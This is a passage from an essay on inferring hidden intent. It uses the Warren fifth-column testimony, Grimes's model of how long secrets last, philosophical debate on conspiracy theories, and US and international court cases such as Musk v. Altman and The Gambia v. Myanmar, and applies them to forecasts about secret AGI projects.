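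The main example in Yudkowsky's *Absence of Evidence Is Evidence of Absence* comes from a book by the psychologist Robyn Dawes. On 21 February 1942, eleven weeks after Japan attacked Pearl Harbor, Earl Warren, then attorney general of California and later Chief Justice of the United States, testified to a congressional committee in San Francisco. The committee wanted to know what to do about people of Japanese descent on the West Coast, whom many Californians suspected of being a "fifth column", a hidden group waiting to help the enemy from within.

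Nobody had reported any sabotage. According to the hearing record, *National Defense Migration* (1942), Warren called this "the most ominous sign in our whole situation". It convinced him, perhaps more than any other factor, that the saboteurs had timed their attack for a later date. The chairman suggested that they "would be fools to tip their hands now", and Warren agreed, saying that isolated acts of sabotage would have put everyone on the alert and ruined the larger plan.

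Since sabotage would surely have strengthened Warren's belief in a fifth column, its absence should have weakened that belief. A fifth column might well hold back, but an absence of sabotage is even more likely if there is no fifth column.

Some readers of Yudkowsky's post defended Warren by pointing out at least three possibilities: no fifth column, a disorganised one that would strike whenever it could, or a disciplined one waiting for an invasion. The table shows how several weeks without an attack would change the probability of each, starting from invented priors.

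| Possibility | Before | Chance of no sabotage so far | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fifth column | 50% | 100% | 66% |
| Disorganised fifth column | 30% | 20% | 8% |
| Disciplined fifth column | 20% | 100% | 26% |

The defence is partly right. The quiet weeks do make a disciplined fifth column more likely than before, because they nearly rule out a disorganised one. But they raise the probability of no fifth column by the same factor, so the total probability of a fifth column falls from 50% to 34%. Silence is equally likely whether there are disciplined saboteurs or none at all, so Warren needed other evidence to choose between the two.

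Warren offered two other kinds of evidence. One was a set of county maps on which district attorneys had marked land that Japanese people owned or occupied, much of it near aircraft factories, railways, highways and power lines. Farms of every kind tend to be near roads and power lines, and the maps did not mark anyone else's land, so the committee could not tell whether Japanese farmers lived closer to such places than their neighbours did. The other was a lack of reports from Japanese residents. Warren had asked about 40 district attorneys and 40 sheriffs whether any Japanese resident had ever told them of disloyal activity, and none could recall a case, which Warren found "almost unbelievable". Yet by Warren's own account, state and local officers had orders to leave such investigations to the FBI. Informants were talking to federal agencies instead. According to *Executive Order 9066*,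 a chapter from the report of a federal commission that reviewed the affair forty years later, the naval intelligence officer Kenneth Ringle had built an effective network of American-born Japanese informants and shared it with the FBI.

Pearl Harbor had already provided a better test of the theory that saboteurs were waiting for an attack, because Hawaii had a large Japanese population. The commission found that Japan received no help there from sabotage or a fifth column. Curtis Munson, a businessman who gathered intelligence for President Roosevelt, said the same at the time. But the Secretary of the Navy had told reporters in December that a fifth column had been highly effective in Hawaii, and no senior official promptly corrected this false statement. Warren and the committee may have mistakenly believed that the attack had confirmed the theory.

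Two days before Warren spoke, Roosevelt had signed the order that allowed the army to exclude people from the coast. The army then removed more than 100,000 people of Japanese descent from their homes. Ringle had estimated that about 3% of ethnic Japanese in the United States, some 3,500 people, might act as saboteurs or spies, and that the authorities could identify them individually.

### What each added deception costs

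Warren's explanation for the missing sabotage was not absurd in itself, since real conspirators do hide. One failed prediction is not enough reason to abandon a claim about a secret. But its defenders go wrong when they explain every failure by adding another deception and ignore that each addition makes the claim less likely to be true.

In the example of the secret AGI project, the analyst could reasonably have expected three things within five years: a leak, a large new data centre visible to satellites, and some leading researchers disappearing from public life. If none of these happens, a determined believer might say that the staff are under constant surveillance, that the computers are spread among ordinary commercial data centres, and that the researchers publish harmless papers as a cover. The table shows how much each added claim reduces the probability of the whole story.

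| Failed prediction | Deception added to explain it | Share of such projects that would manage it | Probability of the story so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | None | – | 10% |
| Someone leaks within five years | Staff are under constant surveillance | 33% | 3.3% |
| Satellites reveal a large data centre | Computers are spread among commercial sites | 20% | 0.66% |
| Leading researchers disappear from public life | Researchers publish papers as a cover | 25% | 0.16% |

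The first share is the chance of five quiet years from the original example, and the other two are guesses about projects that already involve the deceptions listed above them. The final story and the simpler story that there is no project both fit all the observations perfectly, but the simpler one started with a probability of 90%. When the two are weighed against each other, the final story has a probability of about 0.18%, or roughly 1 in 550.

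The believer gains nothing by adding a deception after the fact. If a project would have only a 20% chance of escaping the satellites, one person might multiply by 0.2 because the evidence is unlikely if the project exists. Another might say the project certainly escaped because it belongs to the 20% that could, and multiply by 0.2 because such projects are unusual. Both methods should give the same number. A believer who adds all three deceptions and keeps the estimate at 10% has left out the multiplication.

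A claim becomes self-sealing when its defenders treat the lack of evidence as a sign of the deceivers' skill. The psychologist Albarracin (2020) describes this as a double bind in *Knowledge Ego Defense and Social Integration in the Processing of Fake News*. Conspiracy theorists ask people to believe a claim because of the evidence, and also to accept that the evidence is poor because somebody covered it up. Albarracin's example is the false claim that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism and that officials have hidden the proof.

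Adding a claim of deception to an explanation is reasonable if it leads to new predictions that could turn out wrong. If a government has spread its computers among commercial data centres, those sites will use more electricity and buy more chips than their paying customers can account for. An investigator can compare the figures, and if the customers account for all of it, the believer should give up the explanation instead of proposing that the electricity company is also involved.

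### How long secrets last

The most important number in the example is the yearly 20% chance of a leak, and so far it has been a guess. The physicist Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, tried to estimate such chances from real cases. Grimes assumed that everyone who knows a secret has the same small chance, p, of exposing it in a given year, deliberately or by accident, and that one leak is enough. If N people know, the chance that all of them stay silent for a year is (1 − p)^N. The probability that the secret has come out after t years is then:

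L = 1 − e^(−t × (1 − (1 − p)^N))

Here e is about 2.718. The part in the inner brackets is the expected rate of exposure per year, and the rest of the formula turns a steady rate into a probability over several years. *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, a later paper by Grimes, calls the process "memoryless", meaning that a secret kept for ten years is no safer than a new one. As the careless and careful projects showed, this can make long silences look more informative than they are.

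Grimes estimated p from three secrets that insiders had exposed. Edward Snowden revealed in 2013 that the US National Security Agency was collecting internet data on a huge scale through a programme called PRISM. In the Tuskegee experiment, American public health officials observed African American men with syphilis for decades without treating them, until Peter Buxtun exposed the study in 1972. Frederic Whitehurst revealed that the FBI's forensic laboratory had been using unsound methods. Grimes assumed that each secret had at least an even chance of coming out by the time it did, and solved the equation for p.

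| Secret | People assumed to know | Years before exposure | Estimated chance of a leak per person per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 30,000 | 6 | 4.09 in a million |
| Tuskegee | 6,700 | 25 | 4.20 in a million |
| FBI laboratory | 500 | 6 | 245 in a million |

The highest estimate is about 60 times the lowest. The next table applies these two estimates to secret AGI projects of two sizes, each with a prior probability of 10%.

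| People who know | Leak rate used | Chance of exposure within five years | Probability that the project exists after five quiet years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | Lowest | 2% | 9.8% |
| 10,000 | Lowest | 18% | 8.3% |
| 1,000 | Highest | 66% | 3.6% |
| 10,000 | Highest | 99% | 0.1% |

With 1,000 people and the highest rate, the chance of exposure in one year is about 20%, as in the original example. With the lowest rate it is 0.4%, so even five years of silence is very weak evidence. An analyst who doesn't know which rate applies can't tell whether silence is strong evidence or almost worthless.

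Grimes concluded that conspiracies of 1,000 people or more "quickly become untenable". The formula supports this at the highest leak rate but not at the lowest, which Grimes used for the main results to favor the conspirators. At that rate, 1,000 people would have an even chance of keeping their secret for about 170 years. Grimes's most striking results are for much larger groups, such as the 411,000 people who worked for NASA at its peak. If the moon landings had been fake and all of them had known, the chance of exposure would have passed 95% in under four years.

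The formula also understates the risk of a leak for very large groups, though this makes little difference for 1,000 people. Grimes set the expected number of leaks per year equal to the probability that at least one person talks, so it can never exceed one, however many people know the secret. Under this formula, even a secret that everyone on Earth knew would have a 37% chance of lasting a year. In *Correction* (2016), published five weeks after the original paper, Grimes fixed a different mistake, which affected only the results for groups whose size changes over time.

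### Secrets that nobody has exposed

The philosopher Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, objects that Grimes could study only secrets that had come out. If 10 of 100 secret programmes come to light after six years and the other 90 stay hidden, the true chance of exposure is a little under 2% a year. A researcher who knew only about the 10, and assumed as Grimes did that they had an even chance of lasting six years, would put it at about 11%. Nobody can correct the error by counting the other 90. Grimes acknowledged that this might make the estimates too high, but thought that other cautious assumptions more than made up for it.

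One of those assumptions was that all 30,000 NSA employees knew about PRISM. Most of them probably did not, so Grimes's estimate of the leak rate per person was too low. Hagen replies that counting everyone in an organization also exaggerates the risk of exposure when Grimes applies the model. Faking the moon landing might have required only a few hundred people to know the truth, not all of NASA. The philosopher M R. X. Dentith, whose criticism Hagen develops, adds that people can work for a conspiracy without knowing that it exists.

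Hagen also disputes the assumption that one leak is enough to expose a secret. An AT&T technician, Mark Klein, revealed in 2006 that the company was giving the NSA access to its customers' data, and two NSA employees, Thomas Drake and William Binney, raised the alarm before Snowden did. The surveillance became an acknowledged fact only when Snowden produced documents. Buxtun, too, tried several times to stop the Tuskegee study before succeeding. Some of Hagen's other examples are much weaker, including disputed confessions about the Kennedy assassination, but the argument doesn't depend on them. The analyst therefore needs to estimate the chance of a leak that convincingly proves the secret, which is lower than the chance that somebody talks.

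Hagen's attempt to refute Grimes outright is less successful. Grimes counted the Tuskegee secret as lasting 25 years, starting when doctors knew that penicillin cured syphilis. Hagen points out that officials had been deceiving the men since 1932, and argues that a secret kept by thousands of people for 40 years proves that such secrets can last. Tuskegee does prove this is possible, but an analyst needs to know how often it happens. Changing 25 years to 40 in Grimes's equation lowers the estimated leak rate from 4.2 to 2.6 in a million, a much smaller difference than that between Grimes's own cases. Tuskegee is also a strange example of secrecy, because the researchers published their results in medical journals.

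The most useful part of Grimes's model for testing hidden-intent premises is the number of people who know the secret. A secret project needs builders, engineers and suppliers, many of whom will understand at least part of what they are doing, but a secret aim may need only a handful of people. If five executives share a private plan, even Grimes's highest leak rate gives a 0.6% chance of exposure in five years, so five years of silence would lower a 10% probability that the plan exists only to 9.9%. Years without a leak can therefore be good evidence that a company has no hidden laboratory, but almost no evidence about why its managers do what they do.

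Who could expose a secret also matters. Hagen notes that Soviet astronomers tracked the moon landing and would have had every reason to reveal a fake. A rival's intelligence service would look just as hard for a secret AGI project, but it might tell only its own government and leave the public unaware. Silence from the press is weaker evidence against such a project than silence from a well-informed rival, but most outsiders can observe only the press's silence.

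### Should all conspiracy theories face the same suspicion?

The dispute over Grimes's model is part of an older one among philosophers. Karl Popper attacked what he called the conspiracy theory of society, the idea that whatever happens, especially wars, poverty and other misfortunes, happens because powerful people planned it. He objected that social life is too complicated for this, and that "nothing ever comes off exactly as intended". On this view, conspiracies happen but seldom achieve what the conspirators wanted, so they explain little.

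Charles Pigden replied in 1995 that Popper had refuted a theory that hardly anyone holds. Someone who thinks a group of officers plotted a particular coup need not believe that plots explain everything. A plan also does not have to succeed completely to explain an event, since a failed coup is still the work of the people who attempted it. By the same reasoning, a government could be running a secret AI project even if the project goes badly and nobody planned most of what happens in AI.

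Brian Keeley's 1999 paper *Of Conspiracy Theories* gives a better reason to be suspicious of theories that have been around for a while. When journalists, courts and investigators look for a plot and find nothing, the believer has to include them in it. The longer this continues, the more people and institutions the believer has to distrust, until hardly anyone is left to trust. Keeley writes that believing the theory then requires "more skepticism than we can stomach". This resembles the growing difficulty of defending a theory by adding deceptions, but it also undermines the believer's own evidence, which usually comes from newspapers, official documents and experts. Someone who rejects all of these sources loses the case for the conspiracy along with the case against it.

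Lee Basham replies that Keeley overestimates how freely information moves. Governments and companies are hierarchies, many of which keep secrets as an acknowledged part of their work, and editors may avoid a story that would damage institutions they depend on. So a theory could survive investigation without assuming a huge number of active plotters. Basham's argument is strongest for military and intelligence work, where secrecy is routine and legal. It is weaker when people with opposing interests, such as rival governments or competing newspapers, have all looked and found nothing.

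Dentith and David Coady argue that people should judge each conspiracy theory on its own evidence instead of reaching a general verdict. Coady gives two reasons for rejecting the common view that conspiracies tend to fail. Nobody knows how many have succeeded, because successful ones stay hidden, and a conspiracy can come to light without having failed, since many need secrecy only until they have achieved their purpose. Hagen's example is the propaganda that led to the Iraq war, which people recognised too late to make much difference. A hidden AGI project might be similar. If it aimed for a two-year lead, exposure in the third year would come too late to undo that lead, even though it would vindicate the people who had suspected the project.

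Quassim Cassam takes the opposite side in *Conspiracy Theories* (2019). Cassam accepts that real plots such as Watergate occur, but separates accounts of them from a class of theories that are speculative, amateurish and opposed to the obvious explanation. In Cassam's view, these theories function as political propaganda, whether or not the people who spread them are sincere, so someone who discusses only the evidence for them will miss their political role. A critic in the tradition of Dentith and Coady can reply that a claim's political usefulness does not make it false, and that nobody can tell which class a theory belongs to without examining the evidence.

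Much of this disagreement disappears if the two sides are talking about different parts of the calculation. The record of similar claims is relevant to the prior, and the details of a case determine the likelihood ratios. Coady and Dentith are right that a low prior is no excuse for ignoring a document that would be very hard to explain if the theory were false. Keeley and Cassam are also right that a theory needs stronger evidence if many similar theories have failed. They could still disagree about which theories count as similar. Many claims about secret state weapons programmes turned out to be true, but far fewer claims that an unseen group controls a whole industry did. A claim about a secret AGI project could belong with either group, so an analyst should say which comparison produced the 10%.

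### Is belief in AGI itself like a conspiracy theory?

The journalist Heaven (2025) applied this kind of suspicion to AGI as a whole in *How AGI became the most consequential conspiracy theory of our time*, published in *MIT Technology Review* on 30 October. Heaven argued that AGI began as a fringe idea, spread through conferences and influential believers, then came to dominate the technology industry. In Heaven's account, nobody can debunk AGI because it has no precise definition, and believers move the expected date when it fails to arrive and feel they have seen a hidden truth. Heaven called a machine smarter than people at everything "a dream, unmoored from reality". In a passage reposted under the title *Are you feeling it?*, the philosopher Shannon Vallor of the University of Edinburgh remarked that computers and the internet existed when people called them the future, whereas AGI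 does not exist.

The comparison between expecting AGI and believing a conspiracy theory fails if it is about secret plots. Grimes uses a standard definition, on which a conspiracy theory explains an event by the actions of powerful people who try to conceal their part in it. The belief that engineers will one day build AGI involves no such people, and the leading companies say openly that they are trying to build it. The Algorithmic Bridge's theory about a hidden OpenAI model and the claim that a government has a secret AGI project come much closer to the definition. Someone can reject both and still expect AGI, or believe one of them and expect the hidden project to fail.

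Heaven's better point is that belief in AGI is self-sealing if "AGI" can mean almost anything and the date can always move, because no observation then counts against it. This is a fair criticism of some believers, but changing a forecast is not always evasive. A forecaster who expected AGI in 2027 and moves the date to 2030 because progress was slower than expected is responding to evidence. It would be evasive to keep moving the date while remaining equally confident that AGI is near. Believers can also answer the complaint about definitions by naming particular tasks and dates in advance, as *AI 2027* did.

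AI systems have improved quickly since Heaven's article, and this has weakened its argument. Less than six months later, Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and its ability to hack major software unaided. Mythos Preview is not AGI, since an AI could excel at hacking and remain poor at other intellectual work. But such progress is more likely if AGI is achievable than if it is a fantasy, so it raises the probability that AGI is achievable. It is also hard to call a belief unmoored from reality when it led people to expect rapid gains that then came.

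Sceptics about AGI can also make their view impossible to refute. If they say, each time an AI masters a new task, that the task never required real intelligence, no future machine could prove them wrong. They too can avoid this by naming in advance a task that would change their minds. And if they would have cited a year without progress as proof that AGI is a myth, they have to count a year of rapid progress as evidence that it isn't.

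## What evidence of hidden intent do courts require?

Courts often have to decide what someone secretly intended, and they seldom have a confession. Judges and juries therefore infer intent from circumstantial evidence, such as timing, conduct and private notes. Courts require stronger evidence as a case advances, because each stage places a greater burden on the accused. An accusation with fairly thin support can start a lawsuit, but stronger support is needed to get access to a company's files, and stronger still to make the company pay.

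### What an accuser needs at each stage

An American civil lawsuit begins with a complaint, in which the accuser alleges facts. The defendant usually asks the judge to dismiss it. If the judge refuses, each side can demand the other's documents and question its witnesses under oath, a process called discovery. Either side can then ask for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial. The table shows what the accuser needs to get past each stage, with a criminal trial for comparison.

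| Stage | What the accuser needs | What success brings |
|---|---|---|
| Complaint | Alleged facts that make the claim plausible | Full discovery |
| Complaint of securities fraud | Alleged facts that make fraudulent intent at least as likely as any innocent explanation | Full discovery |
| Summary judgment | Evidence that would let a reasonable jury find for the accuser | A trial |
| Civil trial | Proof that the claim is more likely true than not (for some claims, clear and convincing evidence) | Damages or a court order |
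| Criminal trial | Proof beyond reasonable doubt | A conviction |

The plausibility test comes from *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly*, which the US Supreme Court decided in 2007. Customers accused the country's regional telephone companies of secretly agreeing to stay out of one another's territories and to obstruct new competitors. The customers knew of no meeting or message in which the companies had agreed to this. They based their case on parallel conduct, meaning that the companies had all behaved the same way.

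The Court ruled against the customers because each company had its own reasons to behave that way. Each wanted to keep newcomers out, and a former monopolist might well avoid competing with its neighbours in the hope that they would do the same. Because companies could be expected to act alike with or without an agreement, a complaint must include some further fact that points to one. The Court added that the accuser does not have to show at this stage that an agreement is probable.

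The customers had one striking quotation, from Richard Notebaert, the chief executive of Qwest, who had said that competing in a neighbour's territory might make quick money "but that doesn't make it right". On its own, this sounds as if he was keeping an agreement not to compete. But in the newspaper article the customers took it from, Notebaert also called such competition economically unsustainable, which is an ordinary reason to avoid it.

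By the same reasoning, several AI companies keeping their best models for internal use is not evidence of a secret agreement, but a message from one chief executive to another proposing a common release date would be.

In *Ashcroft v. Iqbal* (2009), the Supreme Court extended the plausibility test to federal civil cases generally, including those about motive. Javaid Iqbal, a Pakistani man held in harsh conditions after the attacks of 11 September 2001, alleged that the attorney general and the FBI director had approved this treatment because of the detainees' race, religion or nationality. The Court found, by five votes to four, that the officials had more likely wanted to hold suspected terrorists securely until investigators cleared them.

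Critics of these rulings object that the best evidence of a secret motive is usually in the defendant's files, which an accuser may need in order to make a plausible case but can't see until the case is found plausible. Justice Stevens, who dissented in *Twombly*, complained that the lawsuit had ended before the telephone companies even had to deny the agreement. The majority was more worried about the cost of discovery, which can be high enough to make an innocent company pay to settle a baseless claim. The rule spares some defendants that expense, but it also leads courts to dismiss some true accusations.

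In 1995 Congress set a higher standard for investors who accuse a company of deceiving them, requiring their complaint to support a "strong inference" of intent to deceive. In *Tellabs v. Makor* (2007), shareholders accused Tellabs, a maker of network equipment, of telling investors that demand was healthy while it was falling. Its chief executive at the time was the same Richard Notebaert, who later moved to Qwest. The Supreme Court held that a judge must compare the guilty explanation with the innocent ones, and that the guilty one must be "at least as compelling" as any of them. The Court counted Notebaert's lack of an evident financial motive in the defence's favour but did not treat it as decisive.

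An accuser can meet this test even when an innocent explanation is equally plausible. Justice Scalia thought that was too generous. He argued that if a jade falcon disappeared from a room that only A and B could enter, nobody would say there was a strong inference that B had stolen it.

The test also compares explanations with one another, so a complaint could pass even if the accusation is probably false. Suppose a judge thinks there is a 40% chance that an executive lied, a 30% chance that the executive was careless and a 30% chance that the staff supplied wrong figures. Lying is the most likely explanation, so the complaint could survive. But there is a 60% chance that the executive didn't lie, so a jury with the same estimates should find for the defence.

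### Eight departures and a theft

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, failed at the first of these stages. In September 2025 it sued OpenAI for poaching its employees and encouraging them to steal confidential information, including source code. It had already sued one of its former researchers, Xuechen Li, alleging that Li had admitted taking secrets about its Grok model to bring to OpenAI.

Judge Rita Lin dismissed xAI's trade secrets case against OpenAI on 24 February 2026. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code* (2026), Lin wrote that xAI had pointed to no misconduct by OpenAI, only to eight employees who left for it at around the same time. In passages of the order quoted in MLex's *OpenAI wins dismissal of xAI trade secret US lawsuit* (2026), she found that xAI had alleged no facts indicating that OpenAI induced anyone to steal or that the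 former employees used stolen secrets once they worked there. Lin thought xAI might have a case against "a couple of" those employees, but it had sued only OpenAI.

The ruling separates the intent of employees from the intent of the company that hires them. An engineer may copy files to impress a new employer, or to keep a record of several years' work, even though no one there asked for the files. Eight people may leave together because they are friends, because a rival pays more, or because they dislike their managers.

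xAI asked for six more months to strengthen its claims and didn't get them. Its amended complaint, filed in March, described how OpenAI had asked about Li's past projects and considered where Li would best fit. Lin dismissed the case again on 15 June, this time without permission to amend. As Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026) reports, Lin called these steps "routine" and warned that a different ruling could make employers liable whenever they asked about a candidate's past work. In the language of probability, the likelihood ratio of such questions is close to 1, because honest employers ask them too.

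Both rulings established only that xAI had alleged no conduct that would be much more likely if OpenAI were guilty than if it were innocent, not that OpenAI was innocent. Even if the allegations had been sufficient, xAI would have had a hard time proving them. The law firm Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation* raises the question of how xAI could ever have proved that OpenAI used what xAI's former staff took.

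### Brockman's private notes

Musk's own lawsuit against OpenAI got much further, and discovery produced a record of what people on the other side were thinking, which xAI never had. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers set out the evidence in an order of 15 January 2026 in *Musk v. Altman*.

Musk, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever founded OpenAI as a nonprofit in December 2015, and Musk donated about $38 million to it between 2016 and 2020. By 2017 the founders thought building AGI would take more money than they could raise from donors. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever appeared to favour adding a for-profit affiliate. Musk proposed attaching OpenAI to his car company, Tesla, which would serve as "its cash cow", while insisting that OpenAI remain philanthropic.

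On 20 September 2017 Musk sent the others an ultimatum. They could leave and do something on their own, or continue with OpenAI as a nonprofit, but Musk would stop paying until they made a firm commitment. Otherwise, Musk wrote, he would be a fool giving them "free funding" for a startup. Altman replied the next day, "i remain enthusiastic about the non-profit structure!" Brockman sent a similar assurance through Shivon Zilis, an OpenAI board member who worked for Musk.

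Brockman also kept private notes, which Musk's side calls a diary. In September he described the moment as the only chance to "get out from Elon" and asked, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" On 6 November, after Brockman and Altman had reaffirmed their commitment to Musk, Brockman discussed OpenAI's future with Sutskever. Brockman afterwards noted the conclusion that "we truly want the b-corp", a kind of for-profit company with a public purpose, though it was "not super clear how we get there".

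Brockman also wrote that they could not say they were committed to the nonprofit, and did not want to, because "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie". He expected a nasty fight over any conversion and predicted that Musk's "story will correctly be that we weren't honest with him in the end". In another entry, he wrote that it would be wrong, and "pretty morally bankrupt", to take the nonprofit from Musk by converting it without him. Days later, under the heading "our plan", he wrote that "it would be nice to be making the billions" and that "maybe we should flip to a for profit". Yet Brockman kept telling Musk until January 2018 that OpenAI would try its best to remain a nonprofit.

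Musk accused Altman and Brockman of promissory fraud. In California, someone who makes a promise implies an intention to keep it, so a promise made without that intention is a false statement about what the speaker intends. The accuser must prove that the speaker knowingly made a false statement to get the listener to rely on it, and that the listener reasonably did so and suffered a loss as a result. A person who makes a sincere promise and later changes course has not committed this kind of fraud. Musk therefore had to prove what Altman and Brockman intended when they gave their assurances, and OpenAI's later conversion was at most indirect evidence of that.

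Musk reads the notes as a record of deception written while it was happening. On this reading, the founders had decided they wanted a for-profit company, knew their assurances were untrue, and gave them anyway to keep the money coming. The timing of the assurances, which came both before and after the November notes, supports this reading, as does Brockman's private acceptance that a complaint of dishonesty would be correct.

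OpenAI denied any deception. Its lawyers argued that the founders' statements were not factual misrepresentations and came after Musk had given most of the money. At the trial, the company argued that nobody had ever promised to keep OpenAI a nonprofit forever, that Musk knew this, and that he sued because he had failed to gain control of it (Ortutay, 2026, *Federal court rejects Elon Musk's claims against OpenAI*).

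The notes are consistent with that account. The sentence about a lie is conditional, and Brockman may have been warning against a promise the founders might break. People write "Maybe we should flip" when they haven't decided. OpenAI did not create its for-profit subsidiary until March 2019, sixteen months later. Altman had sent Musk a draft of the terms in August 2018, and Musk didn't reply.

The notes are strong evidence that Brockman wanted a for-profit company in November 2017 and felt uneasy about what Musk had heard. They are weaker evidence of a settled plan, and even weaker evidence about Altman, who did not write them. The line about $1 billion is evidence of motive, but it does not show that Brockman had decided to deceive anyone to get the money.

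On a request for summary judgment, the judge must view the evidence in the light most favourable to the side that wants a trial, and draw every justified inference for it. Gonzalez Rogers therefore did not have to choose between the two readings when she wrote that Brockman's notes "could be read to suggest" an intent to deceive. In applying the law, she paraphrased the note as an admission that a commitment to the nonprofit would be "a lie", leaving out the words "if three months later". A jury could have read the note with that condition and decided the other way.

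The judge treated Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, similarly. Musk accused it of knowingly helping the founders breach their duties, a claim that requires actual knowledge, not just a hunch "that something fishy was going on". No witness had testified that anyone told Microsoft of any duty to Musk. But in 2018 its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, had read about OpenAI's commercial plans and wondered in an email whether the big donors knew about them. The judge found that the email, meeting notes and other documents were enough evidence to send the claim to a jury. The judge rejected a separate claim of unjust enrichment because Musk had no evidence that Microsoft had received any benefit directly from him.

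### A verdict about the calendar

No jury considered the fraud claims, because the judge granted Musk's request to drop them on 24 April, three days before the trial began, to "streamline" the case. That left two of the original 26 claims, breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment, according to *Musk drops fraud claims against OpenAI, Altman ahead of trial* (Mekelburg and Burnson, 2026). Musk may have thought the proof of fraud was too weak, or he may only have wanted a story that was easier for a jury to follow, and we can't tell which from his decision to drop the claims.

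After a three-week trial, the nine jurors deliberated for less than two hours and found unanimously on 18 May that Musk had sued too late (Los Angeles Times, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit, sides with OpenAI in bitter feud*). Their verdict was advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers adopted it and dismissed the claims.

Time limits of this kind depend on when the accuser discovered the wrong or should have discovered it, so the verdict concerned what Musk knew and when he knew it. Musk had testified that he suspected a swindle as early as 2017. An accuser who clearly remembers seeing through a deception will find it harder to show that they relied on it or sued in time.

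Both sides claimed more than the jury decided. Musk dismissed the verdict as "a calendar technicality", said there was no question that Altman and Brockman had enriched themselves by stealing a charity, and said he would appeal. OpenAI's lawyer William Savitt told reporters that the jurors had found the lawsuit to be an "after-the-fact contrivance" intended to sabotage a competitor. The jury made no finding about the founders' intentions in 2017 or Musk's motive for suing, so it is wrong to write that a court caught OpenAI's founders lying or that a jury cleared them.

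Musk saw Brockman's notes only because this lawsuit reached discovery. xAI's lawsuit did not, so nobody outside OpenAI knows whether OpenAI's files contain anything comparable about the engineers it hired.

### The only reasonable inference

The International Court of Justice, the United Nations court that settles disputes between states, recently decided a question of hidden intent on the merits. Under the Genocide Convention of 1948, killing members of a national, ethnic, racial or religious group is genocide only if the killers intend to destroy the group, in whole or in part. Governments almost never announce such an intention.

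The court has two demanding rules for proving genocidal intent. The evidence must be "fully conclusive", and when the court infers intent from a pattern of conduct, intent to destroy must be the only reasonable inference. Martin (2026), in *The Meaning of Genocide (Part I)*, warns against conflating these rules, because one concerns how certain the judges must be and the other how they infer intent from conduct. The international lawyer Marko Milanovic argues in EJIL: Talk!'s *Did the Court Change its Approach to Defining or Proving Genocidal Intent* (2026) that "fully conclusive" has in practice been indistinguishable from proof beyond reasonable doubt.

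For years, the International Court of Justice held no state responsible for committing genocide under this test. In 2007 it found that Bosnian Serb forces had committed genocide at Srebrenica, but it did not hold Serbia responsible for committing it. In 2015 it found that forces on both sides of the conflict between Croatia and Serbia had committed serious crimes, but that neither state had proved the other's intent to destroy a group. *From Fact Finding to Fact Proving at the ICJ*, published in Opinio Juris in May 2026, described the rules as "structurally designed" to make findings of genocide rare.

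On 19 November 2026, the International Court of Justice ruled by nine votes to six in *The Gambia v. Myanmar* that Myanmar had committed genocide against the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority, during military "clearance operations" in 2017. The court had never before held a state responsible for committing genocide. It accepted that the evidence supported an estimate of at least 10,000 deaths. More than 700,000 people had fled to Bangladesh.

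The majority kept the old test and worked through the other explanations that Myanmar offered. Prospect's *Genocide, in all the circumstances* quotes the main steps. Myanmar said it was fighting insurgents, who had indeed attacked its security posts. But soldiers systematically shot at people who were running away, and the authorities later built over the villages and settled other groups on the land. A second possible aim was to drive the Rohingya out, but the judges found no sign of a plan to move or evacuate them, and soldiers had fired on people who were already leaving and sunk or overturned their boats. A third was collective punishment, but the judges thought the scale and methods went well beyond what that would require.

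The majority also held that an intent to destroy a group can exist alongside other aims. Klamberg (2026) writes in *The Only Reasonable Inference* that genocidal intent must be the only reasonable inference, but need not be the only intent. A government may also want land, security and revenge. Proof of another aim defeats the accusation only if that aim could reasonably explain the evidence without any intent to destroy. Similarly, evidence that a company executive wants profit doesn't rule out a sincere fear of AI, or the reverse.

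Myanmar had refused investigators access and controlled much of the evidence. The court therefore allowed itself "more liberal recourse to inferences of fact", according to the law firm Akin's *ICJ Renders Historic Judgment In The Myanmar Genocide Case* (2026). The Gambia still bore the burden of proof, as Aceris Law's *ICJ Finds Myanmar Responsible For Rohingya Genocide* (2026) emphasises. An article on Just Security had explained that the accused state never has to prove its innocence, but must either explain its conduct or accept a higher risk that the judges will infer guilt.

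The six dissenting judges had no doubt that Myanmar's forces had committed serious abuses. According to *The Rohingya genocide ruling, explained*, they considered forced displacement and collective punishment each a reasonable explanation for these abuses. They also thought the majority had weakened the test by piling up evidence about context, such as discriminatory laws and hate speech. Cohen and Shany (2026), in *Gambia v. Myanmar*, likewise fear that the new approach makes genocide hard to distinguish from ethnic cleansing. Prospect replies that no circumstantial evidence could meet the dissenters' threshold.

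The dissenters' worry about context is reasonable. A government that only wanted to expel a minority would also pass discriminatory laws and spread hatred, so even a lot of such evidence does little to show whether the aim was expulsion or destruction. The attacks on people in flight are stronger evidence of an aim to destroy, because a government that wants people gone has little reason to sink their boats. Collective punishment is harder to rule out, since it could explain almost any act of cruelty. To exclude it, the majority had to judge how much violence was too much to be punishment, and reasonable judges could most easily disagree about that.

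### What forecasters can and cannot borrow

Courts and forecasters both find it hard to infer intent, but they have different powers and try to avoid different mistakes. A court can order a company to hand over its files, while a forecaster usually has to rely on the kind of evidence xAI had, such as timing, departures and public behaviour. Many of the hidden-intent premises in forecasts about AI would fail the *Twombly* test.

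Of the courts' methods, comparing explanations carries over best to forecasting. A forecaster who suspects a secret motive can write down the strongest innocent explanation and look for facts it fails to explain, as the judges did with the boats. The forecaster should also check whether the two explanations exclude each other, and whose intent the evidence concerns.

Inferences from withheld evidence are weaker outside court. In 2020, the court hearing the case against Myanmar ordered it to preserve evidence, and Myanmar breached that order. A company that declines to send its internal emails to a newsletter writer has broken no duty. Nearly every honest company would decline too, so the refusal is about as informative as a routine denial.

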